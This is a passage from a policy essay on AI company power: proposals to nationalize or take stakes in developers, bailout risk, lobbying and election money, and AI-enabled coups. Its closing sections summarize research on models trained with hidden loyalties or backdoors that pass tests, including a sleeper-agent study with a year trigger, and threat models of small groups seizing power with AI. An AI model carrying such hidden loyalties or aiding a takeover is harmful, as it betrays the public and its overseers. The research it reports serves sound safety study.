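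This would solve the problem of price, because the shares of a failed company are worth little. A bankruptcy court can also let a company out of contracts it can't afford, which might remove much of the $900 billion. The plan could also slow development, because officials would limit training according to how much it would help or harm the public, and would stop pursuing AGI.

So far, though, investors still want to put money into AI companies. Anthropic's shares rose to about one and a half times their offer price within three weeks of going public, and OpenAI, which still loses a lot of money, keeps raising more. The plan would also match salaries to the civil service's, and its authors accept that anyone who objects can work elsewhere. A laboratory paying those salaries might do excellent public research, but it would have trouble staying at the frontier. It would also be expensive to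 run. OpenAI's losses and share-based pay at the rate of late 2026 come to more than a quarter of the roughly $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends on research and development.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to nationalize the companies without waiting for them to fail. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and thinks that a few untrustworthy oligarchs shouldn't control it. He is appalled that Anthropic wants regulators to step in only when a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. That reading is a little unfair, because this is the threshold for officials to block a model, and ordinary law still covers smaller disasters. His better point is that some of the companies' researchers put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent, and the public can't tell whether such warnings are honest. But the public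 would know even less about a classified government project.

A public option would add a government developer and leave the private companies alone. In *AI’s power boom needs a public safeguard*, Kim discusses an earlier example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy government factories on the Tennessee River and lease the dam there. Congress turned him down and later created the authority, which sold cheap electricity while private utilities still supplied most of the country's power. Kim reports that advocates of a similar approach to AI want the government to take a larger role in computing, electricity and data, and in models for areas such as defence and codebreaking.

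A public developer would cost far less than a takeover. With $10 billion a year, less than 0.3 percent of the price of OpenAI and Anthropic, a government could buy a cluster of 100,000 chips and have billions left for staff and training. Its models might not be the best, but hospitals and courts could rely on them, and its engineers would give officials knowledge that didn't come from the companies. Switzerland released a fully open public model, Apertus, in 2025, though it was well behind the frontier. But a public developer wouldn't stop a private company from releasing a dangerous model.

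R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central control or state ownership. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong, since few people want private companies to own nuclear weapons.

### Would a single project be safer?

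The main safety argument for a takeover is that it would end the race between American companies. In the earlier jailbreak example, waiting three months costs $200 million and prevents $400 million of expected damage, unless a rival releases an equally dangerous model during that time. Suppose an American rival has a 60 percent chance of releasing one and a foreign rival, independently, has a 30 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them does is then 72 percent, so waiting prevents only $112 million of damage on average. Because that is less than the $200 million cost, even managers who care about the public would release the model.

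With one American project, the only competitor is the foreign rival. Waiting then prevents $280 million of damage and is worth the cost. But if the project frightens the rival into hurrying and raises the rival's chance of release to 60 percent, waiting prevents only $160 million of damage, and the state would release the model too. A veto that bound every American developer would also end the domestic race, without the $3.6 trillion and perhaps without alarming other countries as much.

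A national project seems likely to alarm China. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let private safety commitments constrain it. American analysts often assume that China's developers are effectively nationalized. The article warns that each government could mistake the other's soft nationalization for military preparation.

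In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively oppose a single project, mainly because it would put so much power in so few hands. They are unsure how merging projects would affect the race with China. A merged project might have a longer lead and could use it to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But pooling all the chips and researchers could also speed up the work, and China might respond by racing harder.

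They are also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer copies of the weights to guard and could get more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would also be the most valuable target in the world. The Manhattan Project was highly secretive, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. To improve security, the government could instead require armed guards and background checks at several private companies.

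A single project would weaken outside checks. In 2026 METR could dispute Anthropic's redactions in public, and rival companies could point out each other's mistakes. An employee of a classified project who did the same might go to prison. The Atomic Energy Commission is a discouraging precedent because it had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics thought it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave regulation to a separate agency. A state AI project would need a separate regulator from the start, with the power to stop the project. That regulator would be vetoing its own government, probably after the president had declared the work essential to national survival.

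Sharing the project with allies might make that easier, since officials in London or Tokyo don't answer to the American president. Aschenbrenner favoured an alliance of democracies, and allies would contribute a lot. For example, a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips. In return, allies could ask for guaranteed access, so that an order like the one in June couldn't suddenly cut them off.

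Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, combined allied governments with private business in this way. Congress created a private American company, Comsat, in 1962. Two years later the United States and a group of allies founded Intelsat. Comsat held about 61 percent of it and managed the satellites. The allies accepted an American majority because they got a working system much sooner than they could have built one, and the American share fell as more countries joined. Allies might accept similar terms for AI, though a partner with a small share would have little power to stop a release that Washington wanted. The Soviet Union, the main rival, stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own satellite organization with its allies in 1971.

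## Can AI companies become too big for the government to let fail or to regulate?

A government can become unwilling to restrain an AI company even if it owns no part of it. If the company's collapse would badly damage the economy or the armed forces, officials may feel they have to rescue it. They may also hesitate to block a model if that could push the company towards collapse. A government that owns shares has another reason to hesitate, because it would lose money.

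### How lenders come to expect a rescue

The standard example of companies that are "too big to fail" is the large banks of 2008. The expectation of a rescue grows in four steps:

1. A company's failure would hurt outsiders. A bank that collapses can't repay other banks, which may then collapse too, and ordinary businesses can no longer borrow.
2. Lenders notice this and expect the government to step in. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, which gave lenders reason to expect similar help for others.
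3. Lenders charge the company less interest, because they think taxpayers would cover part of any loss.
4. The company borrows more and takes bigger risks. Economists call this moral hazard.

To break even, a lender has to charge extra interest of roughly

*d* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

where *d* is the yearly chance that the borrower defaults, *L* is the share of the loan the lender would then lose, and *r* is the chance that the government repays the lender instead. Suppose a company owes $100 billion, *d* is 4 percent and *L* is 50 percent. If nobody expects a rescue, the company pays an extra 2 percent, or $2 billion a year. If lenders think a rescue is 75 percent likely, it pays $500 million.

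Suppose the managers consider a gamble that would double the chance of default. It would add $2 billion a year to the company's interest costs if a rescue were unlikely, but only $500 million if one were likely, so the prospect of a rescue makes them more likely to take the gamble.

Governments find it hard to keep a promise never to rescue anyone. In September 2008 the American government let Lehman Brothers fail, and the next day it rescued the insurer AIG. Two weeks later the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue fund. Share prices plunged, and the House passed an amended version within days.

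### Would an AI company's failure hurt outsiders?

The AI industry owes so much money that its failure could hurt many people outside it. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites figures the International Monetary Fund published in October 2026. Fourteen deals since 2023 involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, tied to $1.4 trillion of promised revenue.

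Many such deals are circular. A chipmaker invests in a customer, and the customer borrows more and spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If demand for AI falls short, the chipmaker loses both its sales and its investment. Nvidia has also guaranteed other companies' obligations, with a maximum exposure of $118 billion.

Developers' promises to buy computing power matter as much as their loans. If Anthropic couldn't meet its roughly $900 billion of commitments, data-center owners would lose income they may have borrowed against. Horowitz also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12 percent return.

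It is hard to tell who would bear the losses if an AI company failed. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, writes in *No AI company is too big to fail* that banks, insurers and pension funds all finance data centers, often through special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that hold a project and its debt. He compares this with the hidden mortgage risks before 2008.

AI companies also strongly affect the stock market. A sell-off in their shares pulled down the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 3.7 percent on November 20, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). But falling share prices alone don't usually lead to a rescue. Technology shares lost trillions of dollars between 2000 and 2002, and the U.S. government let the dot-com companies fail. The recession was fairly mild, largely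 because the losses fell on shareholders rather than banks. The AI industry's debts are therefore a better guide to the danger than its share prices.

Officials also say that national security depends on the developers. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls American AI labs "our shield" against foreign AI. But the country needs the models and the engineers more than the current shareholders. U.S. airlines have often kept flying in bankruptcy while a court sorted out their debts. A bank can't do this easily, because its depositors leave within hours. An AI developer is probably somewhere in between, since its servers could keep running but its best researchers might leave.

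### Do lenders expect a rescue?

Lenders don't seem to expect the government to save every AI company. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, has about $50 billion of debt. Horowitz reports that the annual cost of insuring this debt against default had risen to 13.14 percent of the insured amount (1,314 basis points). If investors expected to lose 60 percent of their money in a default, that price would imply about a 22 percent chance of default each year. The chance they actually expect is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk. Still, lenders would charge far less if they were counting on taxpayers to cover their losses.

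They might still expect a rescue for a few companies at the center, such as Nvidia or OpenAI. That expectation is hard to detect from interest rates. Nvidia is so profitable that lenders would offer it good terms even if they were sure the government would let it fail.

### OpenAI's "backstop"

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help pay for its data centers. She described a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make loans cheaper and let OpenAI borrow more against its chips. Such a guarantee would have committed the government in writing to a rescue that was otherwise only a possibility.

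Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that the company should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix. He put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

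OpenAI still wanted other kinds of help. In October 2025 it had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. Altman treated loan guarantees for American chip factories as a separate matter. A tax credit creates less moral hazard than a guarantee because the government doesn't pay more if the company fails, but it still encourages more building.

### The government's position on rescues

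David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied to Friar that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that others would take the place of any that failed.

Later statements by officials have mostly denied that a rescue would be necessary. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Bessent rejected the idea of "systemic" economic risk from AI in October 2026. TMTPost's *哈塞特反驳AI融资担忧，称该行业不存在被全面抛售的风险* reports that in early November Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House's National Economic Council, said cash-rich companies might step in if indebted ones got into trouble. He later said that AI companies were "really printing money". Mint's *AI boom replicating a dot-com bubble* compares this claim with Anthropic's prospectus, which showed $6.6 billion of cash from operations in the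 first nine months of 2026 but an operating loss of nearly $1.3 billion.

Predicting that no company will need a rescue is weaker than promising to refuse one. Schiff recalls that shortly before the 2008 crisis, senior officials also said the mortgage problem was contained.

Some Democrats want Congress to promise not to bail out AI companies. Maxine Waters and Greg Casar introduced a House resolution on October 29 that would reject emergency loans, capital injections and golden parachutes for executives, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Schiff planned a similar one in the Senate. The House text, quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, would also refuse "exceptional regulatory support" and instead help workers and others harmed by a crash. The resolution isn't binding, so Congress could ignore it in a panic.

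A government can help a company without giving it money, including through regulatory support. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition "covert" bailouts. Their examples from 2026 include a signal from the Securities and Exchange Commission that some data-center debt would escape key rules, and a White House request in November that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. They oppose the industry's expansion and use "bailout" broadly. But limits on liability would make a government veto more necessary, because a company that pays less for an attack has less reason to delay a dangerous model.

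### Too important to punish

The best evidence that a company's importance can weaken enforcement comes from Nvidia, a chipmaker rather than a leading AI developer. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive in November 2026 over a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after pressure from Trump. According to *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Trump said he had told the directors that if they took Huang back, his administration would not penalize Nvidia for any breaches of securities law or export rules. He added that Nvidia's falling share price had helped him persuade them.

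Nvidia's board said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that Jensen Huang's reinstatement posed no risk to national security. Mollman reports in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the shares rose more than 30 percent that day.

Congressional committees and federal prosecutors were still investigating Nvidia, and Bessent had publicly demanded answers about a possible "culture of non-compliance". But if Trump's account is right, he offered leniency on security rules because the company was so important. A developer with a dangerous model might expect similar treatment.

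Officials may also blame regulation when share prices fall. In a CBS News interview (*Transcript*, 2026), Bessent said the sell-off had several causes, including the Democrats' wish to slow data center construction, which had "spooked a lot of investors". An administration that worries more about the market will find it harder to announce that a leading model is unsafe.

### From Intel to a public wealth fund

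The main precedent for a public stake in an AI company is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign over his ties to China. Within weeks Trump changed his mind, and the government agreed to take 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants Intel had already been promised. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion after a sell-off. Even the lower figure is more than four times what the government paid. According to Mint, analysts consider the legal authority behind many of the administration's deals untested.

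OpenAI suggested giving the public a share in AI before Trump discussed it openly. In April 2026, its *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a Public Wealth Fund that could pay Americans directly, much as Alaska gives residents a share of its oil revenue. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Trump had been talking to OpenAI about a stake for more than a year, and that the idea came from Altman.

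On June 5 Trump told reporters that "pieces" of AI companies "could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in them. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but Tech Times described Anthropic as not taking part. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites an early July Financial Times report that Altman wanted each leading developer to give 5 percent of its shares to an American public fund.

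Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more. On June 1 he announced plans for a law that would make leading AI companies hand over 50 percent of their shares. He would spend the money on health care, education and housing. Because his plan is compulsory, unlike Altman's, it would probably raise the question of compensation discussed in the previous section.

In October, Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund that it owns, if shareholders agreed. The fund could receive another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by half, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The plan avoids making the government a shareholder, but Anthropic keeps control and will have a large say in who benefits. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic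 ruled out spending on lobbying and political giving but said little about which groups it would support.

### Non-voting, voting and golden shares

Public shares can give a government very different amounts of control:

| Kind of share | What the government gets | Effect on a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting | Part of the profits and of any rise in value | No formal say, but a financial interest |
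| Voting | The same, plus votes for directors and on major decisions | Influence through the board; 5 percent is rarely enough to decide anything |
| Golden | A veto over listed decisions, even without a large investment | A direct veto, if the list includes releases |

The Intel shares carry votes, but the government agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters and took no board seat. The government also has a golden share in U.S. Steel, received when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in 2025. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary reportedly told the company that Trump would use the share to block the plan.

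A golden share in OpenAI could let officials stop a release without a new AI law, but it would be a poor substitute for one. Unless its terms required it, officials wouldn't have to find a danger, apply the same standard to rivals or defend the decision in court. The steel plant shows that they could also easily use the share for purposes other than safety, such as protecting jobs before an election.

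The government doesn't appear to have acquired shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI by early December 2026. It held stakes in 41 other companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) quotes Trump as saying it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, and Semafor reported on December 1 that he was weighing a purchase. He had earlier worried that buying shares could expose the government to accusations of insider trading.

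### What a stake would do to a veto

In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. A public fund's 5 percent stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. If officials had held back a model and OpenAI's value had fallen 10 percent, the fund would have lost about $4.3 billion, more than 400 times the annual budget of the US office that tests models. The table compares this with Sanders's plan.

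| | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the public's shares | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
| Loss if OpenAI's value falls by 10% | $4.3 billion | $42.6 billion |
| Loss per American | About $12 | About $125 |

Although few voters would notice $12, the officials who run the fund and a president who takes credit for its gains would notice $4.3 billion. The White House has already called the Intel deal a "direct windfall for American taxpayers". Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush think a government stake would make delays to model releases less likely.

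A good objection to this argument is that the federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, which gives it a larger interest in a profitable developer than a 5 percent stake would. It taxes drug companies too, but the FDA still rejects drugs. A small stake might even help by making officials less willing to hold up a useful model.

However, people can't watch tax revenue fall on the day of a decision, as they can with a share price. A share price is also a bad measure of how much a hold harms the public. If customers move from OpenAI to a rival with an equally good model, OpenAI's owners lose a lot, while the customers may lose almost nothing.

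Owning 5 percent of every leading developer, as Altman reportedly suggested, would reduce this problem. If a hold took $85.2 billion off OpenAI's value and rivals gained 60 percent of that, the public would lose $1.7 billion, instead of the $4.3 billion it would lose with a stake in OpenAI alone. A government that owned part of only OpenAI would also gain from blocking Anthropic's models. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that when a referee has a stake in the teams, it "introduces a whole host of problems".

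The government has already tied revenue to security decisions. In 2025 it let Nvidia sell some chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 percent, Osmonbekov reports. Officials may have had other reasons to approve the sales, but under these terms the government gave up revenue whenever it refused one.

Officials' own investments can create a similar conflict. Trump holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, according to financial disclosures reported by CBS News. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. He would still gain if one of his decisions raised the share price.

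### Separating the owner from the regulator

Supporters of public stakes can accept all of this and still want the public to share in the gains. If AI makes a few companies extremely rich while many people lose their jobs, a fund could pay those people something without waiting for Congress to pass a new tax. The government could also limit its conflict of interest by owning non-voting shares through an independent fund whose managers have no contact with the officials who judge models.

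Britain tried a separation like this after it rescued Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008. The government put a separate company in charge of its shares. In 2014, while the state still owned most of the bank, British regulators fined it £56 million for a computer failure that had locked customers out of their accounts. That is encouraging, but fining the bank was an easier decision than blocking a model would be. The fine was tiny for a bank of that size, and much of the money went from a bank the state owned to the state. A long delay in releasing a model could destroy billions of dollars of public wealth.

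Separation also depends on who appoints and dismisses the officials. A president who can dismiss both the fund's managers and the regulator could still tell the regulator to protect the fund, even if a rule barred the managers and the regulator from contact with each other. Congress could give both fixed terms and require the regulator to publish its reasons, so that outsiders could check whether it treated companies in the fund more leniently. Separation would not help with a developer whose collapse would cause a crisis regardless of who owned its shares.

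### Plans for failure and limits on debt

A government's threat to let a company fail is much more believable if officials have already planned how they would respond. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write "living wills", plans that explain how each bank could fail without causing other banks to fail. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer likewise urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for an AI bailout.

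An AI developer's plan would need to cover some problems that banks don't have. Someone would have to keep the models running for hospitals and government agencies. Someone would also have to guard the weights, because a bankruptcy court normally tries to get creditors a good price, and the highest bidder might be careless or work for a foreign government. The company could set aside money for security staff and name a custodian in advance. The plan could also explain how customers would switch to an older model after a veto. Officials would find it easier to block a model if they knew hospitals could keep working without it.

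Limits on debt address an earlier stage. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, so that losses don't immediately reach depositors. For AI, a useful rule would require a developer to be able to pay its bills through a 90-day hold on its best model. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year, or about $17 billion over 90 days if the payments are spread evenly. It raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale, so it could probably meet that requirement even if its revenue fell sharply. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it was losing more than $10 billion a quarter. A long hold might frighten off the investors whose money it needs, and officials who knew this might hesitate to order one.

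Regulators could also limit how much banks, insurers and pension funds lend against data centers, and make special-purpose vehicles disclose who bears their losses. Schiff wants regulators to reduce such risks before a crisis. These rules would slow some construction and favor companies that can pay for data centers out of profits, such as Google, over younger rivals.

That is a serious drawback, because Sacks's argument against bailouts only works if other developers can take a failed company's place. Private rescues of the kind Hassett mentioned could weaken that argument too. In 2008 JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns and the failed bank Washington Mutual, and came out of the crisis larger. If Google or Microsoft absorbed a failing developer, taxpayers might pay nothing, but officials would have fewer alternatives the next time they wanted to refuse a release. Antitrust officials should count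 that against the merger.

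## Could an AI company come to overpower the state?

An AI company could gain power over a government by influencing the people who make the rules, by becoming a supplier the state can't do without, or by helping someone seize power. AI companies and their backers spent heavily on lobbying and elections in 2026. Governments have begun to depend on AI companies in a few areas, but no one is known to have tried to seize a country with AI.

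### Lobbyists and former officials

From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Each sum was a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for frontier models and on antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and who should pay for data centers' electricity, among other issues.

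These sums are small for such companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying. Anthropic's revenue in the same three months was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it earned back its lobbying costs in about 17 minutes. But low spending doesn't prove that lobbying has little effect, because lawmakers with few technical staff need someone to explain how a model works, and a company can do that cheaply.

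Companies also recruit people who know government. In June 2026, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. Christopher Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, sits on that board. Technology executives have also taken government roles. In June 2025, the US Army Reserve made four of them lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's product chief and Meta's technology chief. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, then for several months led Trump's effort to cut federal agencies while also running xAI.

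### What the election money achieved

Two networks of political funds fought over AI rules in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. It had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First wants stricter oversight, and its main fund had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

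| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's high success rate partly reflects how many of its candidates were in safe seats. An Intercept analysis, relayed by HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

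The best-known fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost even though his side spent more. The victory also cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation from Brockman, who withdrew it after OpenAI's employees protested.

Elsewhere, voters' dislike of the industry seems to have mattered more than its money. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, industry-linked funds spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost. Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. He spent more than $445 million nationwide,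 nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined.

Even a winning candidate may not do what a donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. The fund's money could still be useful in Congress, because most laws need 60 votes in the Senate. Blocking a new AI law therefore usually takes only 41 senators, while passing one that creates a government veto would usually take 60.

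### Founders who can't lose a vote

At several developers, very few people decide how to use this influence. When Anthropic went public, its seven founders kept control through one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share carries no right to profits, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast its votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

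Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder also has about 1.6 percent of the votes through ordinary shares. The founders therefore control about 61 percent of the votes together, while owning about a tenth of the company. The trust elects a majority of the board, though thezvi thinks the founders could overrule it with the employees' support.

Anthropic's reason for giving its founders control is that they should be free to put its mission before profit. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus about decisions that could reduce the value of their shares. Founder control makes it easier to delay a dangerous model, but it also means that ordinary shareholders couldn't stop the founders from releasing one.

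Musk has more control than any of them. xAI became part of his rocket company SpaceX in 2026, and he was due to hold 85 percent of SpaceX's votes after its share sale, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. SpaceX's rules would also send some shareholder disputes to private arbitration instead of court, according to filing excerpts described in CNA's *Exclusive-Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*.

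Voting control doesn't always decide what a company does, however. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. A developer's staff can overrule those who formally control it as long as the company can't do without them. They would lose some of that power if AI could do most of their work.

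### When the state needs the company

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how economic power could turn into political power. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies absorb more and more of the economy until they can launch the equivalent of a national strike by cutting a country off from essential software.

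Something a little like this has already happened with spacecraft. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking crews to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. SpaceX also depended on the US government, which provides about a fifth of its revenue.

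A supplier's power over a government depends largely on how long the government would need to replace it. Suppose a national tax office would lose $50 million a day without its AI model. If the office has tested another model and can switch in 5 days, a shutdown would cost it $250 million. If it needs 120 days, a shutdown would cost $6 billion, and the supplier can demand much bigger concessions. Carvalho accepts that his scenario requires leading companies to stay well ahead of their competitors. Open-weight models only a few months behind would greatly weaken the threat, at least for routine work.

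### Altman's three scenarios

Developers could also come to depend on one another. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years, about $45 billion in total, for computing power at a data center in Tennessee. A competitor therefore controls some of the machines Anthropic needs.

In mid-October 2026, Altman described a much more extreme version to OpenAI's staff. He gave three ways in which the race to build superintelligence might end, according to The Information's report as relayed by The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*:

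- **An international inspector.** A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, would audit the strongest systems before release. Inc. Russia adds that it would also track computing power and energy use.
- **A joint laboratory.** The main developers would merge or work under one organization, like the physics laboratory CERN, and supply models to member countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
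- **A single winner.** One developer would build AI that improves itself, become overwhelmingly rich, and "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that run AI).

Altman called the last outcome terrible and seemed to favour the inspector. OpenAI's founders had proposed one in May 2023, but Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* pointed out at the time that a country can expel inspectors, as North Korea had done to the IAEA's. A joint laboratory would end the race between its members but would also leave no rival strong enough to restrain it.

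Altman named the single-winner scenario after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, but the name is misleading. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave melting all GPUs as an example of an action drastic enough to stop anyone from building a lethal AI, and he now campaigns for an international ban.

A leading company could deprive its rivals of chips by outbidding them, without destroying any. If its model earned $6 an hour from each chip and its rivals' models earned $2, it could buy every available chip at $3 an hour, a price that would bankrupt the others, and still make a profit. American antitrust law might not prevent this. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a claim of predatory bidding for supplies requires proof that the bidder sold its own products below cost, and this company would still be selling above cost. But Google designs its own chips, and Nvidia has a strong reason to avoid ending up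 with only one customer.

### A takeover without followers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed argument about an outright seizure of power. It starts from the fact that nobody can take over a country alone, because a coup needs soldiers to hold buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops into parliament. Some commanders held back, lawmakers voted to lift the decree within hours, and Yoon later lost his office.

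AI that could replace these people would remove the need to persuade them. It would also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. With 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. With 20 people, it is 82 percent. Real people influence each other, so the exact figures mean little, but a plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be exposed.

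Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers:

1. **AI that is openly loyal to one leader.** A president or chief executive could replace staff with systems that follow his orders. A civil servant who receives an illegal order can resign or call a journalist, but a system built to obey would do neither.
2. **Hidden loyalties.** A few insiders could train a model to serve them while it behaves normally in tests. If the army and the civil service adopted that model, the insiders would have agents in both. A model that helped train its successor could pass the loyalty on.
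3. **Exclusive access.** A small group with a much stronger model than anyone else's could use millions of copies to plan a coup, break into military systems or design weapons.

There is some evidence for the first two. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed its instructions. This behaviour was far from a coup and was easy to spot, but a hidden loyalty might be harder to detect. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 but to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour.

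The argument applies to heads of government at least as much as to company founders. Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025) covers three kinds of takeover: a military coup, a private group that builds its own AI-controlled forces, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle the checks on his power. Only the private group has to build its forces from nothing; a president already commands soldiers, police and tax collectors, and has to worry only about whether they will obey. This is a good reason to be wary of contract clauses that forbid an AI system to refuse government requests, such as the one American procurement officials drafted in March 2026.

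### Do the assumptions hold?

The argument assumes that AI can replace enough of the people needed for a takeover. In 2026, AI can write code and plan, but no country has robots that could occupy a capital, so a plotter would still need armed people. But if AI ran an army's communications, intelligence and drones, a few loyal units might be enough.

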